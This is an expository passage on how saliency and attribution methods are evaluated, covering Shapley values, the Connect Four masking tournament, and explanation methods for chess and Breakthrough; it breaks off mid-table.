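# Game-based evaluation of saliency methods and the problem of high-dimensional, redundant inputs

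## Saliency maps, partial inputs and the problem of scoring an explanation

An attribution method, or saliency method, scores each feature of an input by its importance to one output of a machine-learning model. For an image classifier, the features are pixels or patches of pixels, and the scores, drawn over the picture as a heatmap, form a saliency map. A developer might use such a map to check whether a network that detects tumours responds to the tissue or to a hospital's stamp in the corner of the scan. Many methods exist, and two of them can produce quite different maps for the same prediction by the same network, so anyone who relies on them needs a way to tell a good map from a bad one.

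### Three families of method

*Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022) compares attribution methods by having them play Connect Four, and distinguishes three families of these methods.

Local linearisation approximates the model near the given input with a linear function and uses that function's coefficients as the scores. The simplest case is the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes very slightly. LIME, a widely used method, runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a linear model to the results.

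Heuristic backpropagation methods, such as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT, start at the output and pass relevance back through the network layer by layer, using hand-designed rules to divide it among the units. DeepLIFT scores each unit by the difference between its activations on the actual input and on a reference input that the user picks as neutral.

Partial-input methods compare the model's outputs when only some of the features are known. They have the most explicit theory of the three families, and most of it comes from cooperative game theory, where the problem is to divide a team's earnings among its members.

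### Characteristic functions, Shapley values and sufficient sets

The central object in that theory is the characteristic function *v*, which assigns a number *v*(*S*) to every subset *S* of the *d* features. In game theory, *v*(*S*) is what the members of *S* could earn without the others, while in explanation it is the model's output when only the features in *S* are known. A partial input is an input with only some features shown, and a mask is the choice of which features to show.

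Suppose a photograph is cut into three patches: a snout, a left ear and a right ear. A toy classifier outputs "cat" if, and only if, it receives the snout and at least one ear. Let *v*(*S*) be 1 when the patches in *S* produce that output and 0 otherwise. Then *v* is 1 for the snout with either ear and for all three patches together, and 0 for the other five subsets, including both ears without the snout.

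The Shapley value of a feature is its average marginal contribution to *v* over all the orders in which the features could be revealed. Three patches have six orders, and in each of them exactly one patch tips the answer to "cat":

| Order of revealing | Patch that tips the answer |
|---|---|
| snout, left ear, right ear | left ear |
| snout, right ear, left ear | right ear |
| left ear, snout, right ear | snout |
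| left ear, right ear, snout | snout |
| right ear, snout, left ear | snout |
| right ear, left ear, snout | snout |

The snout therefore gets 4/6, or 2/3, and each ear gets 1/6. The same numbers follow from a sum over subsets:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

The inverse binomial coefficient averages over all subsets of one size, and the factor 1/*d* then averages over the *d* possible sizes. For the snout, the empty set contributes 0, each single ear contributes 1/2 and the pair of ears contributes 1. These add up to 2, and dividing by 3 gives 2/3. The subset formula printed by Wäldchen and colleagues omits the factor 1/*d*, so it would give the snout 2 and each ear 1/2, a total of 3 instead of 1. The error doesn't affect their results, because they estimated Shapley values by sampling orders,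 and their formula for that is correct. That formula agrees with the weights in Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the paper that made Shapley values popular in machine learning.

The Shapley value is appealing partly because of a uniqueness theorem, which shows that only it satisfies four conditions at once: the scores add up to the total to be shared, interchangeable features get equal scores, a feature that never changes anything gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores for each game.

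A minimal sufficient set is a set of features that preserves the model's output but would no longer do so if any feature were removed. The toy classifier has two: the snout with the left ear, and the snout with the right ear. Logicians call such a set a prime implicant. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) applied the idea to classifiers in a strict form, which requires the decision to stay the same for every possible setting of the other features. One of the paper's examples is a model of university admissions with four yes-or-no features: work experience, first application, passed entrance exam and good grades. For an applicant with a "yes" on all four, the paper's table of decisions gives three minimal sufficient sets: work experience and good grades; first application, passed entrance exam and good grades; and work experience,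 first application and passed entrance exam.

A set is "minimal" here if it has no superfluous members, and minimal sets can differ in size. Wäldchen and colleagues define the term more narrowly, as the smallest *S* for which *v*(*S*) equals the value of the full input. Only the pair would meet their definition.

### Why a classifier has no characteristic function

All of this requires *v*, which an ordinary classifier does not supply because it is a function of the complete input. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) calls such a model "undefined on partial input". *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), which traces 26 explanation methods to the single idea of removing features, calls the missing object a subset function. A subset function takes an input and a set *S*, and its output may depend only on the features in *S*.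 A network trained on whole photographs is not a subset function, because it needs a number for every pixel, and zero represents black rather than an unknown value.

So anyone who wants *v* has to construct it, usually by replacing the hidden pixels, and each choice of replacement gives a different *v* for the same network. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel arrays, called the data manifold, because a few underlying causes (objects, lighting, camera position) fix most of the pixel values together. An input is on-manifold if it resembles the model's training data and off-manifold if it doesn't. Most replacements produce off-manifold inputs. For example, a photograph with randomly scattered blacked-out pixels is off-manifold for most classifiers. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) points out that if a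 classifier happens to output "dog" whenever it receives many random black pixels, the Shapley values for a photograph of a dog will partly measure that quirk.

Frye and colleagues write the two options side by side. Let *f* be the model's output for the class in question, *x*<sub>S</sub> the visible features, and *x'* a data point from which the hidden ones come:

$$v_{\text{off}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x')}\bigl[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{on}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x'\mid x_S)}\bigl[f(x')\bigr]$$

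The off-manifold version fills in the hidden features from any other data point, whether or not they fit the visible ones. The on-manifold version averages only over complete inputs that agree with the visible part. Frye and colleagues tested both on generated data with a known correct explanation. Each data point had 20 features. In 99 per cent of the points, all 20 were noisy readings of one hidden binary variable. In the remaining 1 per cent, the outliers, the first five were readings of its opposite. A model learned to detect the outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation had to give the five highest scores to the first five features. Off-manifold Shapley values failed this test in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, because mixing features from different data points had itself created outliers. The on-manifold error rate was far lower at every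 noise level.

Off-manifold scores are also easy to manipulate. In a second experiment, the same team retrained an income-prediction network to suppress its dependence on sex. Its predictions matched the original network's on 98.5 per cent of the data, yet the off-manifold Shapley value for sex fell to zero. The on-manifold values were nearly the same for both networks.

That is a good argument for staying on the manifold, though doing so has drawbacks. On-manifold values credit a feature for the information it carries, even if the model's formula never uses that feature, which may not help someone who wants to know which inputs enter the computation. The distribution of the hidden features given the visible ones is also hard to learn for images. Lundberg and Lee defined their *v* with that conditional distribution and then approximated it as if features were independent. According to *shapr*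 (2025), which describes a software package for the conditional version, this shortcut is still widely used because it takes much less computation.

### Why explanations are hard to score

When two methods each produce a map for the same prediction, there is usually no correct answer to compare the maps against. Image datasets often record where an object is, but not what the classifier relied on. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), a paper on a newer heatmap method, notes that its own test against the object's outline penalizes even a faithful map if the classifier exploits the background.

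People could judge the maps instead. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations by how much human involvement they require. Application-grounded evaluation has experts use the explanations in their real work, as when doctors make diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation gives lay people a simplified task. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal proxy for quality instead of people. Experiments with people take time and money and often need ethical approval. Even a well-funded experiment cannot rely on viewers to tell a strange model from a bad explanation. If a map for the label "ship" highlights the water, either the network recognises ships by the water or the map is wrong, and a viewer who expects the hull to matter will reject the map in both cases.

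The functional tests are meant to measure faithfulness, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines as whether an attribution describes what the model does, rather than what a person would do with the same input. It lists several measures of faithfulness that are not equivalent. One checks whether the scores add up to the change in the model's output, a test that some methods always pass because of how they are defined.

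The usual proxy task for images is pixel-flipping, which alters pixels one after another, starting with those the map scores highest, and records how quickly the classifier's performance falls. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) developed this into a way of ranking heatmaps, since a better map should give the highest scores to the pixels whose alteration most reduces performance.

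In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, Biessmann and Refiano (2021) tested whether a proxy of this sort tracks what people get out of an explanation. They used ten photographs of happy or angry faces and a network that classifies emotional expressions, and computed maps with three methods: the plain gradient, LRP and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient with a modified backward pass. For each map they showed only the highest-scoring pixels, in ten steps from 5 to 60 per cent of the image. Sixty-two people, recruited online, had to name the expression or say that they could not tell. They did best with guided backpropagation, then LRP, then the gradient, and the gap was widest when about 15 per cent of the pixels were visible. Biessmann and Refiano then gave the same kind of masked photographs to the network. Its accuracy did not rank the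 methods consistently, and at some mask sizes it was highest with the gradient, the worst method for people.

The human ranking is not enough to show that the machine score was wrong, because it measures legibility at least as much as faithfulness. The outline of a smile helps a person name the expression whether or not the network used it. The machine ranking has a different weakness. The network had to classify faces with up to 95 per cent of their pixels masked, which its training had presumably not prepared it for, so its answers may reflect its behaviour off the manifold more than the quality of the maps. A fairer functional test would need a model trained on partial inputs, which Wäldchen and colleagues set out to build with their Connect Four players.

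### Redundancy

A photograph is larger than a game board and also more redundant. Redundancy means that several separate parts of the input contain the same task-relevant information, so any one of them can be lost without harm. The toy cat's ears are redundant because *v* stays at 1 when either ear alone is hidden but drops to 0 when both are.

Features can be correlated without being redundant. Frye and colleagues give an example with two features, which can be read as disease severity and treatment intensity, and a label that stands for death. Sicker patients get more treatment and die more often, so all three variables are positively correlated. But among equally ill patients, more treatment slightly lowers the risk of death. Treatment therefore adds information that severity does not contain, and neither feature can replace the other.

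Redundancy also depends on the task. In the outlier data described above, all 20 features are strongly correlated, and almost any one of them is enough to infer the hidden variable of an ordinary data point. But the last 15 features cannot replace the first five for detecting outliers, because an outlier looks exactly like an ordinary point when the first five are hidden.

Photographs tend to contain redundant information about what is in them. A dog has two eyes, a lot of fur and often a lead, and neighbouring pixels are nearly identical. In their conference slides, Wäldchen and colleagues list the extension to "real-world tasks (high-dimensional, high redundancy)" as a challenge. A Connect Four board has 42 fields, while an image at the common resolution of 224 by 224 has 50,176 pixels, so a contest that works on the board may not work on the image.

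## How the Connect Four tournament ranks attribution methods

In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping pieces of their own colour into an upright board with seven columns and six rows. Each piece falls to the lowest free field in its column, and the first player with four pieces in a line wins. Wäldchen and colleagues built a version to test attribution methods, in which each side is a team of two. The masker sees the whole board and reveals the colours of half the pieces to the player, a neural network that chooses a move from this information. An attribution method acts as the masker, and its player should win more often if the method picks out the colours that matter for the move.

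Wäldchen and colleagues claim that this design removes the ambiguity about what a partial input is, makes off-manifold evaluation unnecessary, and lets the methods compete directly. The first two advantages depend on how the player learns to handle missing colours.

### Hiding colours but not pieces

The network receives the board as three grids of zeros and ones, which mark the red pieces, the blue pieces and the free fields. To hide a piece's colour, the masker sets its entry in the red or blue grid to zero. The grid of free fields doesn't change, so the input still shows that the field is occupied. This third grid adds information only when some colours are hidden, because otherwise the free fields are exactly those marked in neither the red nor the blue grid.

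The tournament hides only the colour of a piece, because a player that can't see the piece at all may try to drop another one into a full column. It would then lose for a reason that has little to do with the quality of the mask. In Connect Four, Go and Hex, a player who knows which fields are occupied can make legal moves without knowing the colours. In chess and draughts, legality depends on the colour and type of the pieces, so Wäldchen and colleagues left those games out.

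A network treats a zero in both colour grids as "unknown" only if it has been trained to, as it was for Connect Four. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) raises the general problem that, unless the training changes too, nothing teaches an agent that a placeholder marks a missing feature.

### Three agents

The agents learned by playing against themselves, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that makes successful moves more probable while limiting how far each update can change the network's behaviour. The network's policy output gives a probability for each of the seven columns, and its value output predicts the result as a number between -1 and 1. A win earned a reward of 1, a draw 0 and a loss -1. An illegal move incurred a penalty of 2 and ended the game. The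 strongest programs for such games combine a network with a search through possible continuations, but Wäldchen and colleagues left out the search because they wanted to explain the network's own decisions.

Three agents were trained, differing only in the maximum share of pieces whose colours could be hidden. The maximum was zero for FI ("full information"), half for PI-50 ("partial information") and all for PI-100. On every turn of training, a share *p*<sub>h</sub> was drawn at random between zero and the agent's maximum, and the colours of that share of the pieces, also chosen at random, were hidden. On turn 20, for example, a share of 0.3 meant six hidden colours.

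To check that the agents could still play, the team had each play 1,000 games against Monte Carlo tree search, a program that chooses moves by simulating many continuations of the game. More simulations make it a stronger opponent.

| Simulations by the opponent | Win rate of FI | Win rate of PI-50 | Win rate of PI-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.972 | 0.793 | 0.684 |
| 1,000 | 0.936 | 0.66 | 0.469 |
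| 2,000 | 0.91 | 0.497 | 0.328 |

An older Connect Four agent, whose design the team had extended, scored 0.896 against 1,000 simulations. FI is therefore a strong player, and learning to handle missing colours clearly weakens play. The team also compared the agents with a perfect solver over one game of 41 moves. FI and PI-50 each gave the highest probability to the optimal move 39 times, and PI-100 did so 29 times. One game is weak evidence, but the researchers also report that they couldn't beat PI-50 themselves. They chose PI-50 for the tournament.

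The researchers also had to check that seeing more colours helps, because an agent used to a typical number of hidden colours could play worse when it sees more. They hid colours at random and measured how performance changed. No agent ever beats the perfect solver, so against it they measured how long each agent survived. A player who moves at random lasts 12 turns on average. FI survived longest with all colours visible but fell towards the random player's level as more were hidden, because it had not been trained with hidden colours. PI-50 started slightly below FI but stayed above the random player even with no colours visible. PI-100 was the weakest with all colours visible and survived slightly longer when it saw fewer. Against tree search, and against copies of themselves with full information, all three agents won less often as more colours were hidden.

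### From the network's outputs to importance scores

A network that accepts boards with missing colours gives a value to each set of visible colours, which is what a characteristic function does. Let *s* be a position with *t* pieces, *s*<sup>(S)</sup> the same position with only the colours in *S* visible, and *a*\* the move to which the network gives the highest probability on the full board. Wäldchen and colleagues define one characteristic function from each output:

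$$v^{\text{pol}}(S) = P\bigl(a^*; s^{(S)}\bigr), \qquad v^{\text{val}}(S) = V\bigl(s^{(S)}\bigr)$$

The policy version is the probability that the network assigns to its original move when given only *S*. If that probability is 0.5 without a colour and 0.8 with it, the colour's marginal contribution to that set is 0.3. The value version is the predicted result of the game. The team used the policy version because the policy output chooses the moves, while the value output is used only in training.

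A colour's Shapley value is then its marginal contribution averaged over all the orders in which the colours could appear. A board with 20 pieces has about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> orders, so they have to be sampled. Early in every order, fewer than half the colours are visible, and PI-50 was never trained on such boards. The team therefore introduced partial Shapley values, which use only orders in which at least half of the other colours come before the one being scored.

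The paper's formula for this restriction requires at least *p*<sub>h</sub>*t* earlier pieces, while the text places the scored piece among the last *p*<sub>h</sub>*t*. These conditions agree only at *p*<sub>h</sub> = 0.5, the setting that worked best. At *p*<sub>h</sub> = 1 the printed formula would leave no orders, so the team presumably implemented the version in the text.

Partial Shapley values keep three of the four properties that uniquely determine the ordinary Shapley value, but they no longer add up to the total. For example, if *v* is 1 when at least half the colours are visible and 0 otherwise, every partial Shapley value is zero, because *v* changes only in the part of the order that the restriction excludes. Failing to add up to the total matters little in the tournament, which uses only the ranking of the pieces.

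The team wanted each estimate to lie within 0.01 of the true value with a probability of at least 99 per cent, and calculated that this takes about 26,500 sampled orders. The figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the error of an average when one knows only the range of the samples. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, give the general form for Shapley values:

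$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)\, r^2}{2\epsilon^2}$$

*m* is the number of samples, ε the largest acceptable error, δ the acceptable probability of exceeding it, and *r* the difference between the largest and smallest possible marginal contributions. With ε = δ = 0.01 and *r* = 1, the formula gives about 26,500 samples.

But *r* = 1 is correct only if revealing a colour can never make the original move less probable, and it can, for instance when the new colour suggests a threat elsewhere on the board. Marginal contributions can therefore lie between -1 and 1, so their range *r* is 2. Because the formula squares *r*, Hoeffding's bound requires about 106,000 samples. With 26,500 samples, it guarantees an error of at most 0.02 with the intended probability of 99 per cent, or at most 0.01 with a probability of only 47 per cent.

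The slip probably made little difference. Even in the worst case covered by Hoeffding's inequality, where every contribution is either -1 or 1, the standard error of an average over 26,500 samples would be about 0.006. Most colours change the probability of a move by much less than 1.

The amount of computation is the bigger obstacle to applying the method to images. The number of orders in the bound doesn't depend on the number of features, but each order takes about one run of the network per feature. For a board with 20 pieces, 26,500 orders take roughly half a million runs, while a single map for an image of 224 by 224 pixels would take about 1.3 billion. Faster sampling schemes exist, but Wäldchen and colleagues didn't use them because their inputs were small.

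They also approximated minimal sufficient sets. Finding these exactly is infeasible for general networks, so they fixed a size *k* and looked for the set of at most *k* colours that brings *v*<sup>pol</sup> closest to its value on the full board. To make the search manageable, they allowed a colour to be partly visible, with a mask value between 0 and 1, and applied the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a standard tool for this kind of constrained optimisation. The resulting mask values serve as importance scores, and the method is called Frank-Wolfe in the tournament. However, partly visible colours never occurred in training, so the search leaves the manifold. The continuous mask nearly always preserved the right move, but the move sometimes changed once they kept only the *k* highest-scoring colours and hid the rest. On photographs, where the hidden part has to be filled with something, the same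 kind of optimisation has produced a bird's head that was not in the picture.

### One turn of the tournament

Suppose there are 21 pieces on the board. PI-50 receives all 21 colours, and its most probable move becomes the decision to explain. The attribution method then scores the network's inputs. For each occupied field, Wäldchen and colleagues add up the absolute values of the scores in the red and blue grids, so evidence against the move counts as much as evidence for it. They ignore scores on free fields and in the third grid. The masker shows the 11 colours with the highest totals (half of 21, rounded up) and hides the other ten. PI-50 then receives only this masked board and samples its move from its policy probabilities. The opposing team does the same with its own attribution method.

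Both teams use the same network, so apart from luck, only the masks can make one team better. The tournament hides half of the colours, which is about the largest share hidden during PI-50's training, so the inputs stay on the manifold, though at its edge. In one position that the paper illustrates, PI-50 had blocked an opponent's winning line by playing in the second column. When given only the colours chosen by LRP, or only randomly chosen ones, it moved elsewhere and left the win open.

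However, the tournament rewards winning, while a saliency map explains a decision, and a feature can determine a decision without affecting the outcome. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) illustrates this with an agent at a road junction where left and right lead to the destination equally fast. The agent turns left if it sees a certain sign and right otherwise. Shapley values for its policy correctly give the sign a large score because it decided the turn, even though it has no effect on how quickly the agent arrives.

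When two columns in Connect Four are equally good, a faithful map highlights the colours that led the network to choose one over the other, but revealing those colours doesn't help the player win. A less faithful method can even score higher when the network's move is bad. PI-50 loses about a third of its games against tree search with 1,000 simulations, so some of its moves must be mistakes. If a mask hides the colours that led to a mistake, the player may find a better move. Such cases may largely average out over 1,000 games, since a good player's reasons for a move are mostly reasons why the move is good. Still, the win rate measures faithfulness only indirectly, and less well for a weaker player.

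Beechey and colleagues propose a characteristic function that measures performance directly. Its value is the expected result when the agent acts on its best guess in one position with features hidden, then continues with full information. These scores would be closer to what the tournament rewards.

The network being explained also plays on the masked board. This avoids a problem that Beechey and colleagues describe, in which a policy trained separately on partial observations no longer corresponds to the agent it was supposed to explain. But the ranking therefore holds for PI-50, a network trained for this contest. The tournament can't test explanations of FI, because FI never learned to act on missing colours. Most networks that people want to explain haven't learned to act on missing inputs either.

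### The results

Nine maskers took part. Six used heuristic methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input), LRP, guided backpropagation, DeepTaylor (a relative of LRP) and DeepShap (which combines DeepLIFT's rules with ideas from Shapley values). The last four of these are backpropagation methods. The seventh masker used the Frank-Wolfe method. The other two were baselines, one revealing every colour and the other a random half. Each pair played 1,000 games, 36,000 in all, and a draw counted as half a win. Shapley sampling was not part of this round robin.

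The conference slides by Wäldchen and colleagues contain the full matrix of win rates. The table gives four of its columns.

| Masker | Against full input | Against DeepShap | Against Gradient | Against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepShap | 0.263 | – | 0.573 | 0.871 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.254 | 0.502 | 0.579 | 0.861 |
| Frank-Wolfe | 0.294 | 0.501 | 0.587 | 0.848 |
| Gradient | 0.217 | 0.427 | – | 0.819 |
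| LRP | 0.167 | 0.392 | 0.487 | 0.810 |
| DeepTaylor | 0.226 | 0.433 | 0.497 | 0.805 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.113 | 0.259 | 0.314 | 0.676 |

The slides list standard deviations of roughly 0.01 to 0.03 for these win rates, so gaps of one or two hundredths are within the noise. DeepShap, guided backpropagation and Frank-Wolfe are tied, with win rates against one another between 0.496 and 0.503. Each of them beat the gradient, LRP and DeepTaylor at rates between 0.567 and 0.616, a lead too large and consistent to be luck. The gradient, LRP and DeepTaylor also differ little from one another. SmoothGrad lost to every method except the random masker.

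The player with full input beat DeepShap at a rate of 0.737 and the random masker at a rate of 0.935. Seeing only half the colours therefore weakens play even when a good method chooses them, and weakens it much more when the choice is bad. The tournament can separate the methods only because good and bad choices differ in this way.

The team suspects that SmoothGrad did badly because its noisy copies are not valid boards, which would fit the general worry about off-manifold inputs. The claim about avoiding such inputs applies to the player, but the attribution methods may still use them to compute their scores. Frank-Wolfe also uses them, and it finished in the top group.

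Frank-Wolfe had an advantage because it searches directly for colours that preserve the player's move. Wäldchen and colleagues find it impressive that DeepShap and guided backpropagation kept up without such a search. Guided backpropagation had also come first with the human viewers in Biessmann and Refiano's experiment.

The ranking might have depended on revealing exactly half of the colours. To test this, the team plotted the win rate against the share of hidden colours, in what are called information-performance curves. PI-50 played a copy of itself that saw every colour, while each attribution method in turn chose which colours to hide from PI-50, from none up to half. The win rate falls more slowly with a better method, and the curves confirmed the order from the tournament. Because they come from the same network and game, they can't show whether the order would hold for others.

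Some illegal moves remained, because the player draws its move at random and sometimes picks a full column. The illegal-move rates in the slides' table are no higher than 0.06, and most are between 0.01 and 0.03. Guided backpropagation and Frank-Wolfe have the highest rates, so illegal moves can't explain why these two did well.

### A test with a known answer

Wäldchen and colleagues also tested the methods on positions where they thought they knew the correct explanation. If a move completes a line of four, the three pieces already in that line should be the reason for it. The researchers had the agent play against itself and collected 500 final positions in which its confidence in the winning move was at least 90 per cent. For each method, they counted how many of the three highest-scoring pieces belonged to a completed line.

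Partial Shapley values did well, finding at least two correct pieces on at least three-quarters of the boards. DeepShap, guided backpropagation, LRP and the plain gradient did much better, even though they have the least theory behind them and partial Shapley values have the most.

Frank-Wolfe generally did worse than Shapley sampling, even though it tied for first place in the tournament. With a small *k*, it tended to find either all three pieces or none. When it found none, it had often chosen colours that pointed to the same move for a different reason. With a large *k*, it gave many pieces the maximum score, and choosing among them at random produced mediocre results.

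The disagreement over Frank-Wolfe comes from mild redundancy. A column can win the game for one player and also block the opponent, so two separate sets of colours may each lead the network to the same move, like the two ears of the toy cat. In the tournament, either set is enough for the player to make the right move. In the test on winning positions, only the completed line counts as correct, on the assumption that the network relied on it. That is plausible for a player that finds a winning move 99 per cent of the time, but the researchers inferred it from the rules of the game and didn't observe it inside the network.

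### Why Shapley sampling did poorly

Sampling over all orders gave worse results than stopping at half, for PI-100 as well as PI-50, even though PI-100 should have been ideal for ordinary Shapley values because its training covered every share of hidden colours. The team investigated and found that PI-100's policy was essentially random on many boards when more than half the colours were hidden.

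Their explanation is that with almost no colours visible, there is no best move to learn. The network should then give every column a nearly equal probability. PPO includes a term that rewards spreading the probabilities out, but its weight was only 0.01, against 1 for the policy term, so the network could prefer some column for no good reason. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every number of visible colours, so about half of each score came from boards on which the output was mostly noise. Although the network had been trained on partial inputs, it had not learned a meaningful output for these boards.

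Wäldchen and colleagues suggest Q-learning as a remedy. It trains a function *Q*(*s*, *a*) to predict the result of making move *a* in position *s*. The predictions must be consistent from one turn to the next, so the value of a move should equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best move that follows (the Bellman equation). This target remains well defined when the network receives almost no information about the position, because the prediction with the smallest average error is then a cautious one, such as an even chance of winning. For classifiers, they propose an "I don't know" answer that is penalized less than a wrong one. In their slides, they also suggest a simpler option, using the value output instead of the policy.

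Scores computed from the value output explain the predicted result rather than the choice of move. In noughts and crosses, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws. Beechey and colleagues consider a position in which such an agent must block a line or lose. Its value function predicts a draw in every position, so every square gets a Shapley value of zero, including the two squares with the opposing pieces that make the block necessary. The zeros correctly explain the prediction, but they would be useless for identifying which squares the player needs to see. The effect would be weaker for Connect Four agents that sometimes win and sometimes lose, because their value function isn't constant. A masker based on the value output would still favour colours that help forecast the result over colours that help choose the move.

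Later work has taken up parts of the idea. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a value function that takes the set of visible features as an extra input and learns with a loss in the style of deep Q-learning. It predicts performance, measured as the return an agent can expect if some features are hidden from it in one particular state. But according to *ReShap* (2026), policies trained in the usual way are still generally undefined on partial inputs.

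### What the design relies on

The tournament works because Connect Four has several convenient properties:

- It has few features, and they are discrete. There are at most 42 colours, each either red or blue, so random masks during training cover the possibilities reasonably well.
- Neighbouring features depend on each other only weakly. A random arrangement of equal numbers of red and blue pieces can still be a valid position, so a hidden colour is hard to guess from the pieces around it.
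- There is a known way to hide a feature. The player has learned what a missing colour looks like, and it can still tell which moves are legal.
- Performance falls as information disappears. If it didn't, a good choice of colours would bring no advantage.
- The outcome is objective. The rules decide who has won, and nobody has to judge whether a map looks convincing.

Even here the features are not fully independent. Players alternate, so a board with 20 pieces has ten of each colour, and a mask that showed exactly the ten red pieces would reveal the colour of the rest. A player would have to learn to count to exploit this, and the tournament's masks come from importance scores, which are unlikely to select exactly the pieces of one colour.

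Photographs lack most of these properties, and in their slides Wäldchen and colleagues describe the method as working so far only for certain abstract games. A footnote in the paper gives a reason why random hiding, which was enough to train PI-50, would fail on pictures: "the image can likely still be inferred by inpainting", which means filling in the missing parts from what surrounds them. If half the pixels disappear at random, nearly every gap still has visible neighbours of almost the same colour. A network that learned to fill the gaps would therefore lose very little information, and a masker would gain almost no advantage by choosing its pixels well instead of at random.

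## From board positions to game screens: chess, Sudoku and Atari

Wäldchen and colleagues left chess out of their tournament because a player that can't identify the pieces can't tell which moves are legal. Researchers who explain chess programs usually remove a piece instead of hiding it. The program can evaluate the new position without special training, but removal changes the game as well as the player's information. For example, removing an idle queen ruins the position, while a player who didn't know about the queen might still find the right move.

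### Chess: which pieces explain a move?

In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) illustrate the problem with a position in which the chess program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the plan, but removing it changes the program's evaluation so much that two earlier saliency methods, by Greydanus and colleagues and by Iyer and colleagues, mark the queen as important.

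Their own method, SARFA, looks for pieces whose removal affects the chosen move in particular. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the program's estimate of the result after move *a* in position *s*, let *â* be the move it chose, and let *s'* be the position without the piece. The first term, specificity, compares the chosen move's share of the total before and after removal:

$$P(s,\hat a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a)-P(s',\hat a)$$

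If removing the queen lowers the value of every move equally, the shares stay the same and Δ*p* is zero. The second term, relevance, checks whether the removal reshuffles the other moves. SARFA computes their shares without *â*, measures the difference *D* between the old and new shares (the Kullback-Leibler divergence), and combines the two terms in a harmonic mean:

$$K=\frac{1}{1+D}, \qquad S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

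With Δ*p* = 0.6 and no change among the other moves, the score is 0.75. If *D* is 4, *K* drops to 0.2 and the score drops to 0.3. The relevance term is debatable because a piece that supports both the chosen move and several alternatives gets a lower score, even though the chosen move depends on it.

To test SARFA, Puri and colleagues collected 100 chess puzzles with a single correct move. Three experts, all rated above 2200, marked the important pieces, and a majority vote settled disagreements. SARFA separated marked from unmarked pieces with an area under the curve of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and scored higher than both earlier methods. The team also gave 15 puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000, with or without a saliency map.

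| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 77.5 s |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67.0 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.8% | 71.0 s |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.6% | 102.3 s |

The paper's text describes the maps of Iyer and colleagues as marginally better than no map, but its results show that players did much worse with them. Highlighting the wrong pieces can evidently make players perform worse than they would with no map.

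Both tests compare the maps with what people find important or useful, so neither directly measures faithfulness to Stockfish. The gap between human judgment and what Stockfish relies on is probably small for puzzles with one forced solution, where a strong program and a strong player have to account for the same threats, but it could be much larger in quiet positions.

Puri and colleagues acknowledge three other limits. SARFA can't show that an empty square matters, removing a piece can produce an invalid position, and the method tests each piece separately. If two knights protect the same bishop, removing either one may change nothing, in which case both get a score near zero.

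Shapley values avoid this last problem by considering combinations of pieces. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) applies them to Stockfish 17.1, treating every piece except the kings as a feature and using up to 10,000 reduced boards per position. The empty set has a natural meaning, because a board with only two kings is a draw. Many other subsets are illegal, for instance because the side to move is already giving checkmate. Spinnato then switches the side to move and, if the position is still illegal, counts it as a draw. This gives every subset a value, but some of the values are for a different game situation.

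In one of Spinnato's examples, Black is winning and a white pawn gets a score in Black's favour because it blocks White from giving checkmate on several of the reduced boards. The score doesn't mean White would be better off without the pawn in the actual position, and Spinnato warns against reading it this way. The paper illustrates the method with selected positions and doesn't test it against other methods.

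*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) explains moves in words, using ideas such as passed pawns and restricted pieces, instead of scoring single pieces. It tests whether these ideas distinguish good positions from bad ones in continuations that the explanation hasn't used. The paper states that this test doesn't measure whether the ideas reproduce the engine's internal reasoning.

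### Breakthrough: letting the result of the game decide

*Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson, 2024), a dissertation from Reykjavík University, comes closer to the Connect Four tournament because it judges saliency maps by win rates. It uses Breakthrough, a game in which each side starts with two rows of pawns and wins by getting one to the far side. Pálsson used a five-by-six board and trained a network in the style of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, on 630,000 games.

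Seven attribution methods scored the pawns in 10,000 positions. Pálsson then removed either the highest- or the lowest-ranked pawn of the player to move and had the agent finish the game against itself. The table gives the win rates for positions that the network rated as even. With no pawn removed, the player to move won 51 per cent of games from these positions.

| Method | Highest-ranked pawn removed | Lowest-ranked pawn removed |
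|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.31 | 0.46 |
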